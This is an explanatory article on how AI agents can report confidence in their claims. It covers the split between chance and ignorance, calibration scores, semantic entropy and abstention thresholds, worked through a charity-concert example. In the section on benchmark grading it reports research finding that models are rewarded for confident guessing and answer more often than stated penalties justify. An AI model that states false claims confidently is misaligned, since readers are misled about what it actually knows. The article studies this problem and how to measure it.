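# How AI agents report confidence in their claims, and whether they can separate chance from ignorance

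## Kinds of uncertainty and how confidence is scored

A language model learns to predict text and answers by generating it piece by piece. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reads what they return, and acts again. At the end it usually writes a report made up of claims, which are statements that can each be true or false. Some of those claims will be false, and a confidence report from the agent helps readers tell which. It gives how probable each claim is, why doubt remains, what the claim rests on (its basis), and whether anyone checked it (its verification status). Most concepts in this field come from statistics and weather forecasting, where people scored stated probabilities decades before language models existed.

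Suppose the organisers of a charity concert ask an agent to get their website ready. Its report contains three claims, and next to each one stands "70% sure":

- The winner of Saturday's prize draw will be someone who bought a ticket online.
- The concert hall opened in October 1998.
- The tests pass.

The 70% for the draw comes from counting, since online buyers hold 700 of the 1,000 tickets. The draw is fair, so nobody can make a better estimate before Saturday. The hall's opening date is already fixed, and the 70% for October 1998 reflects how well the agent recalls its training text. A minute's check of the hall's website would move that figure close to 0% or 100%.

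The tests are different because the agent can run them. They are small programs that check whether the booking page works. If the agent ran them and they passed, 70% is far too low. If it never ran them, the figure is a guess, and the organisers would much rather it ran them. The agent may also have run them several times and got mixed results, since some tests both pass and fail on the same code. The organisers can't tell from the number alone whether to wait, look something up or run the tests.

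### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt due to chance or ambiguity, and it remains however much the agent knows, as long as the question stays as posed. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt due to missing knowledge, and more data, a search or further reasoning could reduce it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces "aleatoric" to the idea of probability as the stable frequency of an event and "epistemic" to the idea of probability as a degree of belief.

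*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be split evenly between the two options in both cases. A dictionary would remove their uncertainty about the word but not about the toss.

Two coins illustrate the difference between chance and ignorance. The agent knows that one coin is fair. The other is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, at even odds, and the agent doesn't know which. For both coins, the right probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. Looking at both sides of the trick coin would remove the uncertainty about it, but inspecting the fair coin wouldn't help the agent predict the next toss. Similarly, one toss of the trick coin reveals the result of every later toss, while the fair coin's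 probability of heads is still 50% after a thousand tosses.

The phrase "given the question as posed" matters most when a question is ambiguous. If the hall has two concerts on Saturday and someone asks when "the concert" starts, knowing more about the hall won't determine which one they mean. Asking "which concert?" would help, but it replaces the question with a better one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude more generally that the two kinds of doubt depend on the setting, so changing what the agent may observe can turn one into the other. Researchers disagree about exactly where to separate the two, and ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists definitions that contradict each other, but the coins are classified the same way under the definitions used here.

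The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) match an ambiguous request with a clarifying question, and a missing fact with a search or a handover to someone better informed.

### Splitting the doubt into bits

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a claim that is true with probability p, the entropy in bits is

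H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A yes-or-no claim made with 50% confidence has 1 bit of entropy, the maximum possible. At 70% confidence the entropy is 0.88 bits, and at 100% it is 0.

Now suppose that several models fit everything the agent knows. "Model" here means any complete hypothesis that assigns a probability to the outcome. It could be the bias of a coin, or one full setting of the numbers inside a neural network. The agent's overall probability is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by how credible each model is. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) splits the entropy of that average into two parts:

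total entropy = average entropy within the models + disagreement between the models

The average uncertainty within the models stands for aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the doubt that would remain, on average, if someone revealed which model is right. The disagreement between the models is the remainder, and it stands for epistemic uncertainty. It equals the information about the outcome gained by learning which model is right, which statisticians call mutual information. It can't be negative, because averaging different predictions only makes the result less definite, and it is zero when all the models predict the same thing.

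For the fair coin, there is one model, which gives heads a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it entropy within the model, since a single model leaves no disagreement to count (1 = 1 + 0). For the trick coin, there are two models, which give heads probabilities of 1 and 0. Each prediction is certain, so the average entropy within the models is 0. Their average prediction is 0.5, so the total is again 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between the models (1 = 0 + 1).

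Most real claims involve both chance and ignorance. Suppose the agent in the test example has tried to fix a bug and can't tell whether the fix worked. Some of the tests are erratic, so the whole set passes on 90% of runs if the fix worked and on 50% if it didn't. The agent considers both possibilities equally likely, so its overall probability that the set will pass is 0.7.

- Total: H(0.7) = 0.88 bits.
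- Average within the models: H(0.9) is 0.47 and H(0.5) is 1, which average to 0.73 bits.
- Disagreement: 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits.

Finding out whether the fix worked would therefore remove only about a sixth of the doubt about the next run. Someone would have to repair the erratic tests to remove the rest. The same arithmetic applies to the other two claims. The draw has a single model, which gives a probability of 0.7. The date has two hypotheses, "it was October 1998" and "it was not", with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the answer is certain under either one.

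| Claim, each at 70% | Total (bits) | Within models: chance | Between models: ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online buyer wins the draw | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Hall opened in October 1998 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| The tests pass | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between chance and ignorance a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either depending on which models are allowed. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that the chance figure also reflects ignorance, because it averages over the learner's own beliefs. In the example, the table gives 0.73 bits of chance in the tests, but the true amount is 0.47 bits if the fix worked and 1 bit if it didn't.

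Measuring disagreement requires several models, but a deployed language model is only one setting of its parameters. Lin and colleagues note that treating this setting as the only candidate sets the disagreement term to zero and attributes all the doubt to chance, including doubt that comes from missing knowledge. Doubt about an opening date the model has only partly learned is then treated the same as doubt about a lottery draw. Researchers work around this by, for instance, training several slightly different versions of the model and comparing their answers.

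### Calibration and discrimination

Checking a single claim can't show whether 70% was the right figure, because 70% is compatible with the hall having opened in October 1998 and with it not having done so. Scoring confidence requires many claims, each checked for whether it was true, and there are two properties to look for.

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well its confidence ranks true claims above false ones. An agent can have either without the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard example of calibration without discrimination. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

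Three measures do most of the work in this literature.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The scorer sorts the claims into groups with similar confidence, often called bins, and in each group takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true. ECE is the average of those gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |accuracy − confidence|

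The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a flat 50% on everything scores 0.25.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts ties as half a win, so a model that gives every prediction the same confidence scores exactly 0.5.

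Suppose an agent puts 90% confidence on each of ten claims, and seven are true. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Each true claim adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 2.50, or 0.25 per claim. The agent would score the same by putting 50% on every claim. If it puts 70% on every claim instead, the gap falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.21, but its confidence still doesn't rank true claims above false ones.

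Suppose the agent instead puts 95% on five claims, all true, and 60% on the other five, two of which are true. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.20, so ECE is 0.125, much worse than with the flat 70%. But among the 21 possible pairs of a true claim and a false one, the true claim has the higher confidence in 15 and ties in 6. Counting each tie as half gives 18 out of 21, or 0.86.

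| Confidence on ten claims, seven true | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% on five, 60% on five | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Anyone who had to act on these claims would want the bottom row, because they could find all three errors by checking only the five claims at 60%. However, the flat 70% scores best on ECE.

The right row gets the best Brier score because the score depends on both properties. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest probability gets the best expected score. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, stating q gives an expected score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 0.7. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes it towards zero.

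A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where a Brier score comes from:

Brier = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so a high value is good. The base-rate term depends only on the share of true claims, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every row of the table. The flat 90% scores 0.04 − 0 + 0.21, and the flat 70% scores 0 − 0 + 0.21. The two-level confidence scores 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.21, so it has the best score despite its imperfect calibration.

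This happens with real models as well. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence (the confidence a model expresses in its output) with agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions of fact and mathematics. The small Qwen2.5 models they tested answered only 28% of the questions correctly. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Giving 28% confidence on every question would have produced a Brier score of about 0.20, so stated confidence did not do much better than a constant. The size of the difference may not carry over to larger models, but the measure with the better ECE can still have the worse resolution and Brier score in a model of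 any size, because this follows from how the scores are calculated.

ECE also depends on how the scorer draws the groups. Ghosh and colleagues tested a third signal, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the same classifier's ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when they used 10 groups instead of 15. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so an agent that adds ten points to every figure keeps the same score. AUROC is therefore adequate for choosing which claims to check first, but a reader deciding whether 90% is safe enough to act on needs calibration.

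All of these measures require someone to judge which claims are true, which is easy for multiple-choice questions and hard for a page of free text. For agents, there is also calibration over a whole trajectory, meaning the full record of actions and observations on one task. Even where judging is easy, developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

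None of the measures separates chance from ignorance, either. An agent that always says 70% and is right 70% of the time will average a Brier score of 0.21, whether over many prize draws like the one in the example or over many half-remembered dates. No honest method can beat that score on the draws, but the agent could have scored close to 0 on the dates by looking them up.

### Estimating confidence without asking

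Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, repeated answers, or activations, without relying on the confidence it states. This estimate is called internal confidence.

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers get low probabilities just because they are long. Six tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.53, and twelve multiply to 0.28. A common correction takes the sixth root of the first product and the twelfth root of the second, which brings both back to 0.9. The corrected score still applies to only one wording of an answer, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them although they are the same answer.

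Agreement among repeated answers avoids some of this. The researcher asks the same question several times with random sampling on, and uses the share of replies that match the most common one as the confidence score. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On mathematics, agreement reached an AUROC of 0.71 with two samples per question and 0.79 with eight, while stated confidence reached 0.73 and 0.81.

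Stated confidence ranked answers slightly better than agreement did in these models, but in the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, it separated right from wrong answers much less well than agreement did. One possible reason, which Del and colleagues raise, is that a long deliberation already works through alternatives that would otherwise show up only across several samples. A plain average of the two signals reached 0.84 with two samples, higher than either signal reached alone with eight, so the two must pick up partly different errors.

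Counting matches works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. For free text the researcher has to decide which replies count as the same, and semantic entropy is the best-known answer to that problem. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned it into a detector for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, the kind that change from one attempt to the next. The procedure has four steps:

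1. Sample several answers to the question (Farquhar and colleagues used ten).
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, as judged by a second model.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group, or simply count them.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If five replies are "Paris" and five are "It's Paris", the entropy over wordings is 1 bit and the entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, is 0. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over token sequences.

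Grouping replies by meaning is the error-prone step. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The same could easily happen with the concert hall's opening date.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured errors in judging whether two answers agree. Models that test whether one sentence implies another gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length. General-purpose sentence comparison tools made the opposite error, giving 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Hoche and colleagues then trained a comparison tool that takes the question as input along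 with each answer. Using it raised the average AUROC to 0.76, from 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

Better grouping can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. If the training text contained a common misconception, all ten replies may repeat it, giving a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such cases.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for a single model, semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric term of the decomposition. A model that gives five different opening years for the concert hall lacks a fact, but the formula attributes the variation to chance because the calculation includes only one model.

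## The case for one probability per claim

The simplest way to report confidence is to give each claim one probability, without splitting the doubt into chance and ignorance. The argument for this starts with decisions. Suppose the concert organisers want to print "opened in October 1998" in the programme, and the agent is 70% sure of the date. A correct date gains them one point, and a wrong one, which would mean a reprint, loses them three. Printing it has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so they should leave it out. In a casual email, a wrong date might lose them only one point, so the expected value would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and they should include it. If they have to decide now, it makes no difference whether the agent's doubt comes from chance or ignorance.

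Programs can also compare and combine probabilities. A program can sort a hundred claims and send the ten least likely to a human checker. It can also calculate that ten claims at 95% each have about a 60% chance of all being true, if their errors are unrelated. A range such as 60% to 90% would be less useful to someone who acts only above 75%, because it spans the cut-off.

### When answering pays

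Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0, where t is a number between 0 and 1. An agent whose answer is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, turns this into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

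If the threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, as in the programme example. Answering then earns an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence, earns 0 at 75%, and loses 0.2 at 70%. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9.

The threshold rule is older than language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites work by Chow from 1970 that showed it is the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases.

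An agent usually doesn't know what an error would cost its readers, but it can serve readers with different thresholds by reporting p and letting each of them decide. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rescaled version of the rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns 0. Now imagine readers with every threshold from 0 to 1, evenly spread, who each act on the claim only if p is above their own threshold. If y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, their average payoff is

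½ × [y − (p − y)²]

The claim contributes (p − y)² to the agent's Brier score, and the agent can't change y. The lower the score, the better the agent's readers do on average. Moon notes that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of threshold scores, a result that goes back to Schervish in 1989.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Errors carry no penalty, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed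 ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use these scores to choose models and training methods, so they argue that benchmarks help confident falsehoods persist.

OpenAI's announcement *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older model has higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one scores −4. A model that always abstained would score 0, which is higher than both.

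Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold in the prompt. Each question would include an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the points for right answers, errors and abstentions. One model can then adjust to whatever penalty is stated. When the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how to trade errors against abstentions, and no single model will do best under every penalty. They also want to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test for falsehoods has little influence compared with the main leaderboards.

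Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA with four frontier models. They tested a simple remedy for false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the remedy cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The remedy improved the scores of all four models at every stated penalty, including zero.

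This proposal tests whether a model answers or abstains, without requiring it to state a probability. A benchmark can fix the threshold in advance, but Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely give one, so an agent that withholds doubtful claims has to choose a threshold for them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated the threshold that GPT-4o uses when nobody specifies one. The model abstained half the time at a confidence of 77%, which is close to what the organisers need for the programme but much too strict for the email. If the agent reports the probability instead, and it is accurate, users can apply their own threshold.

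### Adoption and dispute

Benchmark makers have adopted the penalties more readily than the stated thresholds. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall across professional subjects, scores a wrong guess lower than an abstention. Its net score runs from −100 to 100 and equals 0 when a model gives as many right answers as wrong ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Anthropic used a similar score, +1 for right and −1 for wrong, in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Both scores fix the threshold for answering at 50% confidence.

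Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of language models. According to the weights Raschka lists, accuracy on that test makes up 10% of the index and avoiding false answers only 5%.

The main dispute is whether models follow a threshold stated in a prompt. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, they scored below a model that always abstains. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found several frontier models even less responsive. They almost never abstained, even when the penalties were so extreme that the best policy was to abstain frequently.

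Moon separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of wording, using 12 versions of four small open models. Telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase made the models abstain slightly less. On average, a model declined to answer 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which no fixed belief about the answer could justify. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing the stakes, and differences in wording may also explain some of the disagreement between the studies of frontier models.

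Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better when given this probability (0.46 and 0.31), but changing the threshold still hardly affected how often they abstained on real questions.

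These failures are a reason to ask a model for a probability and have a program compare it with the threshold, rather than ask the model to apply the threshold itself. Moon also tested this approach, after correcting the models' self-assessments with graded answers from the same set of questions. At a threshold of 0.5, the program released answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models were told they could abstain, they answered only 7% of questions. The program scored 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 when the models decided for themselves.

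The gain depended on a correction that suited the questions, because a fixed threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities for that kind of claim. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, PopQA, at a threshold of 0.75 the program did worse than if it had always abstained. Terven and colleagues found a similar result with a separately trained component that scored the answers of Qwen3-14B. On new questions from the set it had trained on, the component released more answers than a corrected self-assessment did (31% against 20%), with fewer errors among them (15% against 23%). On a different set, it also did worse than always abstaining.

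### Getting a number from the model

Three papers established the main ways to get a language model's probability for a claim. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a language model to express useful probabilities in words. The same year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), in which a model judges whether a proposed answer is correct. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that asking models trained to follow instructions for their confidence could give better estimates than using their token probabilities.

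The direct method is to prompt the model to answer the question and give the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer is correct. This needs only one reply and works with any model that returns text. A variant is to request the number in a second message, after the model has answered.

To calculate P(True), a researcher gives the model a question and a finished answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is correct. The researcher then reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, and calculates P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No)). If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the result is 0.75. Some models favour whichever option comes first, so Moon asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results. If a company doesn't expose token probabilities, the researcher can ask the model to state its confidence as a number in the new prompt.

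Both methods show the model one answer at a time, and it may rate each one as plausible even when they conflict. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model with little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan, which might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. The paper's method exposes the conflict by having the model produce rival answers and rate each one separately. A program then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers. Here the total is 120%, so the confidence in each year drops to 60/120 = 50%. If the total is below 100%, the program leaves the confidence unchanged, since the right answer may be missing from the list. It also gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict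 the original answer.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin average this figure with agreement among repeated answers. Compared with the best alternative, the combination reduced calibration error by 0.08 on TriviaQA and 0.09 on SimpleQA. It gave better results with ten calls to the model than agreement alone did with a hundred.

The choice of prompt affects the reported confidence even when the answer stays the same. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models again for their confidence in fixed answers to 99 trivia questions. One new prompt was a paraphrase, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The rewording moved the confidence for between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. The sample is small, but anyone who applies a threshold should keep the prompt fixed and check calibration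 with it.

### Same number, different action

The main objection to a single probability is that the best next step can differ between claims with the same number. Suppose the agent is 50% confident in each of these claims:

- The home choir will sing first. (A fair coin toss on the night will decide.)
- The hall allows food. (The agent hasn't looked, but the hall's website gives the policy.)
- The concert starts at seven. (There are two on Saturday, at three and at seven, and the organisers haven't said which they mean.)

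A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 3, as before. A search costs 0.1 points of time, and a question to the organisers, who don't know the food policy, costs 0.2. The expected payoffs are:

| Claim, each at 50% | Answer now | Abstain | Search | Ask the organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home choir sings first | −1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hall allows food | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Concert starts at seven | −1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

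A rule that uses only the probability gives the same action for all three claims. The best such rule is to search every time, which earns a total of 0.7 points. Choosing the best action for each claim earns 1.7. If the penalty for an error were only half a point, the best action for the choir claim would be to answer despite the risk, while the other two claims would still call for a search and a question.

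Kalai and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their 2025 paper. They note that their definition of an error doesn't cover a question about phones when the person asking meant land lines. They also call the choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" a false trichotomy, and include asking questions among the other ways to signal uncertainty.

A Bayesian can reply that the table contains only probabilities, payoffs and costs. An agent with a full model of its situation would have a probability for each claim and also for each result that a search or a question might return. It could then calculate what decision theorists call the value of information, here with the cost already subtracted:

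value of a search = expected payoff of the best action afterwards − payoff of the best action now − cost of the search

For the food policy, searching a fully reliable website is worth 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 points. If the website is right only 90% of the time, the agent will be 90% sure of one answer or the other after the search. Answering then earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the search is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the website is right only 70% of the time, the agent will still be below its 75% threshold after the search, so it will abstain anyway and lose 0.1 points. Searching is a mistake in that case, even though the doubt is epistemic and the search would reduce it. Knowing that a doubt is epistemic is therefore not enough to choose the next step either.

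The reply is correct as decision theory, but it demands a lot of an agent. The agent must predict what its tools will return, how reliable those results will be, and how much delays and errors would harm the user. It also has to plan ahead, since one search may reveal that another is worthwhile. With ten possible actions and five possible results for each, there are 50 branches after one step and 125,000 after three. The agent's probabilities must also be consistent with one another, and they aren't if it gives 60% to each of two incompatible birth years.

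Even if an agent managed all this, its readers would lack information they need if it reported only the final probability. They could take 50% to mean that no further step available to the agent was worth taking. But the organisers may have options the agent lacks, such as phoning the hall's manager, and they can't tell from the 50% whether a call would help. The agent could add a second claim, "the manager can settle this", with a probability of 95%. People could score that claim like any other, but the organisers would then need two probabilities to decide what to do about one doubtful claim.

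## The case for reporting chance and ignorance separately

An agent could instead give the organisers a second figure for how much of its doubt comes from ignorance. Human experts already report some forecasts this way. A forecaster might tell them there is a 30% chance of rain on Saturday and add that she has high confidence in that figure. The 30% is her claim about how often such weather turns to rain, and her confidence is a separate judgement about whether that figure is right.

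Suppose her records contain 100 days with similar weather, 30 of them wet. A colleague has records of only 10 such days, 3 of them wet, so he also says 30%. If it rains on 6 of the next 10 such days, her figure rises to 36 out of 110, or 33%, and his rises to 9 out of 20, or 45%. New evidence can move his estimate much further than hers, so organisers choosing between hiring a marquee now and waiting for a better forecast have more reason to wait if the 30% came from him.

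### Likelihood and confidence in human practice

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its authors two scales, likelihood and confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both. Likelihood is a probability put into words. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. Readers are not meant to treat confidence as a probability.

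US intelligence agencies make a similar distinction. *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies. It separates an analyst's judgement of how likely an event is from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
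| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An 85% chance is "very likely" to a US analyst but only "likely" to an IPCC author, which is one reason for an agent to use percentages.

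Neither ICD 203 nor the IPCC encourages statements like "30% chance of rain, high confidence". ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. IPCC reports usually give one or the other. When a report gives only a probability, readers can assume that confidence in it is high or very high.

Of the rules in these scales, one from the IPCC comes closest to separating chance from ignorance. Authors may not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is. They have to describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead, so that readers don't mistake a gap in knowledge for roughly even odds. Under ICD 203, analysts should also name the causes of their uncertainty, such as knowledge gaps, and, where appropriate, what new information would change that uncertainty.

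In other respects the scales don't match the split between chance and ignorance. The IPCC also uses likelihood when a question already has a fixed answer, such as whether an observed trend is real, and there the likelihood expresses ignorance. The agent's 70% for the hall's opening date would go on the same scale, and it also expresses ignorance. The confidence scale grades the support for a finding and doesn't measure how much doubt more knowledge would remove.

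The two judgements also limit each other. A paper from NIU, the US National Intelligence University, gives two invented examples. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that she has moderate confidence in this, but it makes no sense for her to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that she has low confidence. The entropy formula also leaves little room for ignorance when the probability is near certainty, because disagreement between models can't exceed the total entropy, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50% but only 0.29 bits at 95%.

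Even trained analysts have trouble separating likelihood from confidence. According to NIU, the factors that matter for one matter equally for the other, agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, and the confusion continued after ICD 203 separated the two judgements in 2015. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that IPCC authors applied their guidance inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear. An agent that reports two figures would therefore need an exact procedure for producing each one.

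### Rewording the question

A single language model contributes no disagreement term to the entropy formula, so researchers have to vary something else. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, varied the question:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, each of which settles what an ambiguous part means.
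2. The model under study answers each clarified question ten times.
3. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. A program computes the entropy of all the answers together and the average entropy within each clarification.

The decomposition looks the same as before, but the labels change places:

total entropy = average entropy within clarifications (ignorance) + disagreement between clarifications (ambiguity)

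Suppose someone asks when Saturday's concert starts, and the clarifications are "the afternoon concert" and "the evening concert". If the agent always answers three o'clock to the first and seven o'clock to the second, each set of answers has an entropy of 0. The combined answers have an entropy of 1 bit, all of which counts as ambiguity. Suppose someone then asks when the hall opened, and the agent says 1997 half the time and 1998 half the time however the question is worded. The total is again 1 bit, but all of it counts as ignorance. For the concert question, the agent can also show the user the clarifications as options.

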